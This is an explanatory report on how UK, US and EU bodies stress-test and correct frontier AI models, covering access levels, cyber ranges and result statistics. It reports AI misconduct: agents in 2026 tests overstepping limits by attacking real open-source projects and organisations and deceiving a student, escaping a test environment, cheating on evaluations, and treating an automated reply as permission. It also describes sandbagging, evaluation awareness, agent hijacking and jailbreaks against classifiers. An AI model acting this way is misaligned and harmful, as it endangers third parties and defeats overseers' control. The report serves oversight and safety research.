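# Government stress-testing and correction of AI systems: methods, access and limits

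## What testing, access and correction involve

Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to learn what harm the models could do and how well their protections hold. Much of this work is stress testing, which means trying to find out what a model can do, or how it fails, under demanding or hostile conditions. The practice is young. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) drew on two years of such tests, in fields from cyber security to biology and chemistry. Developers test their own models too, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to test them as well: developers' safety research follows no common standard, and tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. When a test or an accident exposes a flaw in a system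 already in use, somebody has to correct it. A correction is any change to the system, or to who may use it, that removes or contains the flaw.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute says it tests leading models before and after launch and works with their developers on safety.

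The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body in the US Department of Commerce. It was re-established in June 2025 from an earlier AI Safety Institute, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI works under agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

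The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules against the companies that provide these models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The parts of a deployed service

A chatbot or coding assistant has several parts, which different companies may control. The central part is the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. As the model runs, it produces intermediate values called activations, and the weights and activations together make up its internals. The developer adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen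 requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages, and ordinary software called scaffolding passes the results back to it.

All this runs on servers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune (train further on their own data) through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

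Any of these layers may have a flaw. The weights may contain detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, or they may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. One careless line in a system prompt can spoil the answers of a sound model. A classifier may miss a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A tool may open files that the task never required. A thief may copy the weights from the servers, or an operator may load the wrong version. Changing a usage limit can also create risks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Without any change to the weights, this makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

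An outside tester cannot easily tell which layer of a system produced a response. If a service declines to explain how to culture a virus, the model may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, the system prompt may forbid the subject, or a classifier may have intervened. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor who can only send questions cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. This makes correction harder, because the right fix depends on which layer is at fault. A new filter does not stop someone who steals dangerous weights from misusing them, and retraining is wasted effort if the problem was in the prompt.

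### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. UK AISI, for example, researches how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks. To measure this, a tester might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets.

A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model prevent misuse. The tester acts as an attacker and tries to get forbidden help from the protected product. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, UK AISI's trends report found that safeguards were improving, but that those on every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

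A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, such as whether it stays within its instructions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A good result on one kind of test does not imply a good result on another. A model can be highly skilled at hacking but have strong filters against misuse, or have only mediocre hacking skills and still stray from its task. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who reports results only with the safeguards on may make a system look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

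Two further problems can distort the results. In sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In evaluation awareness, a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, raised the second problem about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception that might be partly due to evaluation awareness. More time with the same questions would not settle the matter, so the tester needs another way to examine the model.

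### How much access a tester has

Query access, also called black-box access, means sending inputs and reading outputs with no view of the internals. In its weakest form, the tester uses the public product like any customer, after release. This tests whether an ordinary user can get harmful help from the service today. It is a poor guide to what the model could do, because safeguards hide the upper limit of its abilities and usage caps may keep the tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. Querying also cannot show that a failure is absent, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that query-only methods miss jailbreaks and backdoors.

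A safeguards-off version is a copy of a model with its refusals or filters reduced or removed for testing. The tester still only sends queries, but can now assess how much the model could help someone do harm if they bypassed its protections. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI such versions.

The next step is to see output probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every one that could follow. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

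P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only send queries needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the interface also returns the probabilities the model assigns to a chosen text, the tester can in a single pass calculate how likely that answer is. Each calculation covers only one exact wording, so the same advice in other words needs another.

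Testers are often allowed to fine-tune the model at about the same level of access. Fine-tuning lets them find out whether a model still has dangerous knowledge that it has been trained not to reveal, and that anyone able to train it a little further could recover. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's internals and, in its fuller form, change them. Casper and colleagues describe a form called "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category. Gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output, let the tester search for an attack methodically instead of by guesswork. The tester can also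 examine activations to see whether a false or weak answer comes with an internal pattern that researchers associate with lying, which a transcript cannot show.

In Casper and colleagues' comparison, holding a model's weights lets a tester do only one thing that they cannot already do on the developer's machines, which is copy the weights. A government with its own copy can test more independently. It can check whether a result holds when the developer neither hosts the test nor picks the version, and it can repeat the test after the product has changed. But the copy also creates one more place from which the weights could leak.

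Records of training and infrastructure are separate from this scale. They include training data, source code, logs and the developer's internal test results. An auditor who finds a flaw using the full weights may still need these records to trace it to a data set or a decision by the developer. The records can also show that the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score means little.

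Researchers disagree on what to call the middle levels of access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when the tester supplies only the data, and white-box when the tester also sets the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning, models with safeguards off, and training records together under "outside-the-box" access. A statement that a government had "grey-box access" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies what the testers could do.

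Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators can often only query frontier models, and their access depends on the developer's discretion. Developers have reason to be cautious, because output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and deeper access might let an evaluator reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site testing and confidentiality agreements can probably manage these risks. That seems reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from other industries.

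### Ways to correct a deployed system

The corrections below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe for users.

| Correction | What changes | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt or classifier | The instructions or filters around the model | The developer; a company that builds a product on the model, for its own prompt and filters |
| Retraining | The weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy and enough computing power, for that copy only |
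| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the faulty one | The developer, or a host that still has the earlier version |
| Restricted access | Who may use the model, how often and with which tools | The developer or the host |
| Suspension | The service stops for a time | The developer or the host, of its own accord or on a government's order |
| Withdrawal of all copies | Every copy goes out of use | The developer together with its hosts and customers, if no copy has escaped their control |

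A correction's severity does not determine how quickly it can be made or how thoroughly it removes the danger. A developer can change a prompt quickly, while retraining takes longer and may still leave the danger in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards the answers people prefer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its capability to produce them. Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the flaw, so their list of corrections also includes withdrawing previous versions. To restrict access, a developer can block one abusive customer, cap the number of prompts, remove web browsing, or shut out everyone except a short list of trusted users.

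Suspending a model, as a US order forced Anthropic to do with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, gets harder as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone had built on Microsoft's chatbot Tay or Meta's science model Galactica when the companies withdrew them, after 16 hours and three days respectively. When other companies have built products on a model, suddenly withdrawing it breaks those products and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. The researchers therefore advise developers to arrange fallback systems in advance. Official guidance has begun to address similar problems for accidents during training and testing. NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices, one of which is to confirm containment before AI agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

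Most of the table does not apply to open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their scheme because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once anyone can download the model. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make people delete the old one.

### Who may test, who may order, who can repair

The power to test a model does not include the power to order a correction, and neither provides the technical ability to make one. UK AISI describes its access as the result of close collaboration with companies, and its account of its work mentions no power to compel them. NIST says CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Both bodies can find a flaw and tell the developer, but the public does not necessarily learn of it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI, now officially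 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models and request access to them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* sets out. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such a request may cover weights and hosting infrastructure, among other things. The Office can also require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. These legal powers are not evidence that the Office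 has inspected any particular model.

Repairing a model takes its weights, its training data, a great deal of computing power and engineers who know the system. For a closed model, the developer has all of these. A government can order the service to stop, and a cloud host can cut it off, but neither can retrain a model it does not hold. A government with its own copy could repair only that copy, and customers would keep using the flawed version until the developer or the host replaced it. Officials who order a fix therefore leave the method largely to the developer, and they need enough access afterwards to check the result.

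## The UK institute's cyber tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI publishes enough about its cyber tests for an outsider to follow one from the choice of threat to the final score. It began measuring models' hacking skills in 2023, when its staff questioned models in a chat window. Later they set "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

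Each of these challenges tests a single skill. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines and may take a human expert weeks, so a model could do well on every challenge and still be unable to carry out an attack.

### From a threat to a score

Designing a harder test starts with a risk model, an account of how an attack would cause damage. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple for this purpose and barely represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In the range called "The Last Ones", the threat is an intruder who already has a way into a company's network and wants to control all of it.

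Experts then build the network out of machines, services and deliberate weaknesses. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), they arrange the weaknesses in a chain that begins where the intruder first gains access. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Because the designers planted the route, they know a solution exists and can measure how far a model gets. The range was less realistic than a company network because it had no active defenders, little of the defensive software that companies often run, and no penalty for setting off an alert.

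Next, the testers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools, a goal and access to the network, then leave it to work alone within a set compute budget. In the April 2026 test of Mythos Preview, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The budget greatly affects the result. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. A low score on a small budget may therefore mean only that the testers stopped too early. AISI had found evidence of this in earlier work with Irregular, a private testing firm.

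The same model can finish the range on one attempt and get stuck on the next, so testers repeat the run. Mythos Preview had ten attempts. Some older models had fewer at the full budget. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 attempts at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million.

AISI reports both the number of attempts that reached the end and the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish any attempts, finished 3 of 10 and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The average includes progress made in failed attempts, but it doesn't measure the share of the work done because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

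Scoring also involves reading what the agent did. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

### What ten attempts can prove

A month after the first test, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 in AISI's first report on it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the May results but warns that it could not confirm the figure from AISI's own page.

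It is tempting to conclude from these scores that the newer Mythos was twice as good as the old one. Some arithmetic shows how little ten attempts can support. Suppose that a model's true success rate is *p* and that its attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is then:

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. After 3 successes, an exact 95 per cent interval excludes values of *p* so low that 3 or more successes would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and values so high that 3 or fewer would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. This leaves a range of about 7 to 65 per cent. For 6 successes, the range is about 26 to 88 per cent.

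The two intervals overlap heavily, so the difference could be due to chance. A direct comparison (again arithmetic) supports this. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, the successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time. Better evidence of progress comes from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

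These intervals account only for chance variation between runs on one simulated network, The Last Ones. They do not indicate how the model would perform on a different network, and more attempts on the same one would not show this either.

AISI also tracks growth in the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new pace or a single jump.

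### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

By May a model had completed both ranges, and AISI needed a harder one. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, and an agent must gain administrator control of the research section. The designers did not deliberately build in a route to that goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

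AISI expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. Calculated by the same method as before, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. Even so, the improvement over the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is plain.

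| Report | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the goal | What AISI had access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | A model not on general release; classifiers probably off |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | A model not on general release; classifiers probably off |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Classifiers probably off |
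| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Cyber safeguards off |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | A pre-release version; cyber safeguards off |

The safeguards were probably off in these tests, since AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes disabling developers' cyber classifiers as standard in its cyber testing at the time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that they were off for Zero Energy. All these scores depend on what the agents did, so AISI could have obtained them with only query access to a safeguards-off version. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before the model's release, according to Diario TI.

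The Zero Energy result has several limits, most of which AISI listed itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, that one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and that the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services. A configuration error also let the models start further inside it than the designers intended, though still without login details. The result therefore shows what the models could do from a foothold inside the network. AISI plans separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

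Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK organisations on their own. His reading seems fair, because the test had no defenders, which made it easier than many real attacks would be, but old systems and careless users make many real networks weaker than Zero Energy.

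Running such a test costs much less than building it. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying these median costs by the number of successful runs gives roughly $2,000 and $4,700, small sums for an institute with a budget of £66 million a year. Skilled people are scarcer than money. The institute had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff, but it needed five months and outside help to build a range that lasted for one round of testing. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

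AISI's reports on these tests give the number of tokens the models used but not the institute's own computing capacity. When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it pointed to the Isambard-AI supercomputer as a national resource for AI research. To test a model through query access, though, the institute may need little more than the simulated network and money for tokens, because the model can run on the developer's servers.

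### How the July 2026 tests reached real people

In this sort of capability test, testers give a hard problem to a skilled agent with its safeguards off and tell it to attack. If the agent can reach anything outside the simulation, the test itself becomes dangerous.

This happened to AISI in July 2026. Its staff were comparing an existing range with a new one, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. They isolated the agents from the institute's other systems but gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, according to OpenAI, but set no rules for using the internet.

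On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived real people in the attempt. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

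By subtraction, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained such an action, against 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

The attack failed because people noticed it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas examined the code and warned the project's maintainer. The student did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and its replies made him doubt his conclusion for a while. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases it was narrowly avoided.

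The software blogger Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had removed the classifiers and put no limits on the network. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It also found that faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Yet agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The set-up, which allowed the agents to reach real people, therefore does not fully explain why they chose to target them.

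Similar accidents happened in developers' own tests that summer. In July, AI agents from an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Irregular had supplied the test environment, which was meant to be offline but was connected to the internet because of a configuration error. Claude had wrongly been told in its instructions that it was offline. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another recognised this but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, and only the newest stopped on its own.

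Containment failed in a different way in each case. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, and a stronger barrier would have helped against that. Irregular left an environment open by mistake, which called for checking the connection before the test. AISI opened its own environment on purpose, which called for deciding whether the agents needed the whole internet.

AISI responded by building finer controls on network traffic into its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It also began introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, and added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It planned to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and to have METR, an independent testing organisation, review the incident. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes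 and the remaining work.

Zero Energy shows some of these changes in practice. AISI ran it offline and monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. But AISI's own review missed the error that placed the models too far inside the network. The error did no damage because the agents had no internet connection to misuse. This supports AISI's view that containment should not depend on the model's good behaviour, and suggests that it should not depend on a flawless set-up either.

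### GPT-6 Astra and attacks nobody asked for

After July, AISI wanted to know whether newer models would also attack targets outside their task. A test of this behaviour has to offer the model a tempting target without exposing anything real to damage. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used other language models to simulate the outside world. When the agent used a tool, one of these models wrote a plausible result. The simulation could pass for the internet, but the agent could not reach a real system or person.

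AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult security challenges before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on software outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Without the number of runs, readers cannot calculate uncertainty intervals for these rates as they can for The Last Ones.

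The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra attacked less often but did not stop. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That claim and AISI's finding may both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because a model can break fewer rules across a broad set of tests and still break more in hard cyber challenges. OpenAI's figure also comes from its own evaluations, while AISI's concerns one kind of situation, which its researchers chose because models had gone wrong there before.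 AISI's result is more relevant to a customer who wants an agent to do security work.

The main doubt about the result is that the model may have attacked because it suspected a simulation and thought nobody could get hurt. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the behaviour, but a follow-up on the July incident makes the explanation less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the original test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.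 That advice seems right, given that the Mythos 5 agent in July used the same reasoning while dealing with real people.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

A failure that occurs in 29 per cent of runs is easy to find. Much rarer failures also matter in a product with many millions of users, and even a large test that finds none is weak evidence that they are absent.

Take a developer that runs 10,000 tests, chosen to represent what users really ask, and sees no failure (the numbers here are arithmetic on an invented case). If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

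(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the service handles 100 million requests a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

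Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to about one in every 47,000. At that rate, a review of 10,000 similar runs would have had about an 81 per cent chance of finding no incidents.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers search for requests that make a model fail rather than sending typical ones, so their failure rate can be far higher than the test suggests. Users may also use a model in ways the testers never thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

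A live service that receives 100 million requests a day handles 300 million in three days, more than any government is likely to test before release. The first real evidence of the rarest failures will often come from monitoring and users' complaints after launch, when the system has to be repaired while people are using it.

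## US testing before release: the CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409

The US government also tests models before release, but it tells the public much less about the results than the UK does. It has two testing arrangements, both voluntary for developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing body, has worked under agreements with individual developers since 2024. In June 2026, an executive order added a separate process led by national security agencies, under rules the White House has kept private.

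### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. The agreements allowed the institute to examine each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies two gaps in the agreements, which did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

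The second gap narrowed on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the timing to officials' alarm at the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

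According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before and after its release and to do research with the developer. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Even counted from August 2024, that is about two a month, a quick pace for a small office. NIST's announcement does not list the models or the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the evaluations were thorough.

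Staff from other agencies may take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST announced in November 2024. Its first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Their expertise matters because a specialist in language models may be unable to judge whether an answer about nuclear or biological weapons is right or would help anyone. A weapons scientist can judge that but may not be free to explain the verdict to a company, so the agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret questions and reference answers.

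According to Reuters, Microsoft said that under its agreement it would test its systems with government scientists "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours" and develop shared data sets and procedures for doing so. That sounds closer to testing how the systems behave than to measuring dangerous skills. No published result shows what came of this plan.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards off, but they are not required to.

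### What testers found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their safeguards. Their descriptions are the fullest public account of what this access can achieve, but the companies chose which findings to reveal.

OpenAI's post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI staff had early access in July 2025, which helped them learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

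OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made these flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI got past those protections by combining ordinary software weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which material an agent reads while working diverts it from what the user asked. The combined attack worked about half the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

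OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. That speed suggests a change to the software around the model rather than retraining. The company's account is clearer about how quickly the fix came than about how well it held up against a new attack.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it much more access than a customer would get, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with the safeguards off, and internal guidance on how OpenAI interprets its policies. The testers could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's safety-monitoring models wrote as they judged a conversation. When an attack got through, this reasoning could show where the monitor had gone wrong.

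The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers. OpenAI says testing and strengthening alternated, so the British testers could attack the improved safeguards as well as the originals. This is better evidence than a single round of attacks followed by a promise to repair. But the post gives no attack success rates from before and after the changes, so readers cannot tell how much harder an attack became.

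Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against requests for help with dangerous weapons. Both institutes received prototypes of the classifiers before deployment, along with models in several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also gave them internal documents about the design and its known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

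Testers who can see a filter's scores can find weaknesses faster than most criminals could. In an invented example, a filter blocks anything it scores above 0.5. A member of the public whose two attempts score 0.51 and 0.99 sees the same refusal twice, but a tester who sees the scores knows that the first attempt nearly worked and can build on it. A flaw found this way may therefore be less urgent than it looks. But criminals have far more time than a government team does before a launch, and the testers' extra access partly makes up for their shorter time.

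The testers found several ways to disguise a harmful exchange so that early versions of the filters missed it. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different harmful requests. Anthropic says it patched individual weaknesses but restructured its safeguards in response to the universal jailbreak, because patching one example would have left the underlying weakness in place. It doesn't give repair times to compare with OpenAI's one business day. Anthropic also says that repeated testing over a long period, with frequent contact between the teams, found more than isolated evaluations would have.

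### Whether CAISI holds any weights

No published primary source states whether developers give CAISI their model weights. NIST says developers "provide CAISI with models" that have fewer safeguards. This could equally mean that CAISI runs the models on its own machines or that it logs in to special versions on the developers' servers.

The provision for classified testing is a stronger hint that some model copies leave the companies' own networks. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a model tested on one has to run inside it. Reuters notes that about a week before CAISI's announcement, the Pentagon had announced agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. But the government would not necessarily have a copy it could open and change, because a company could install a model on such a network and keep control of the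 weights.

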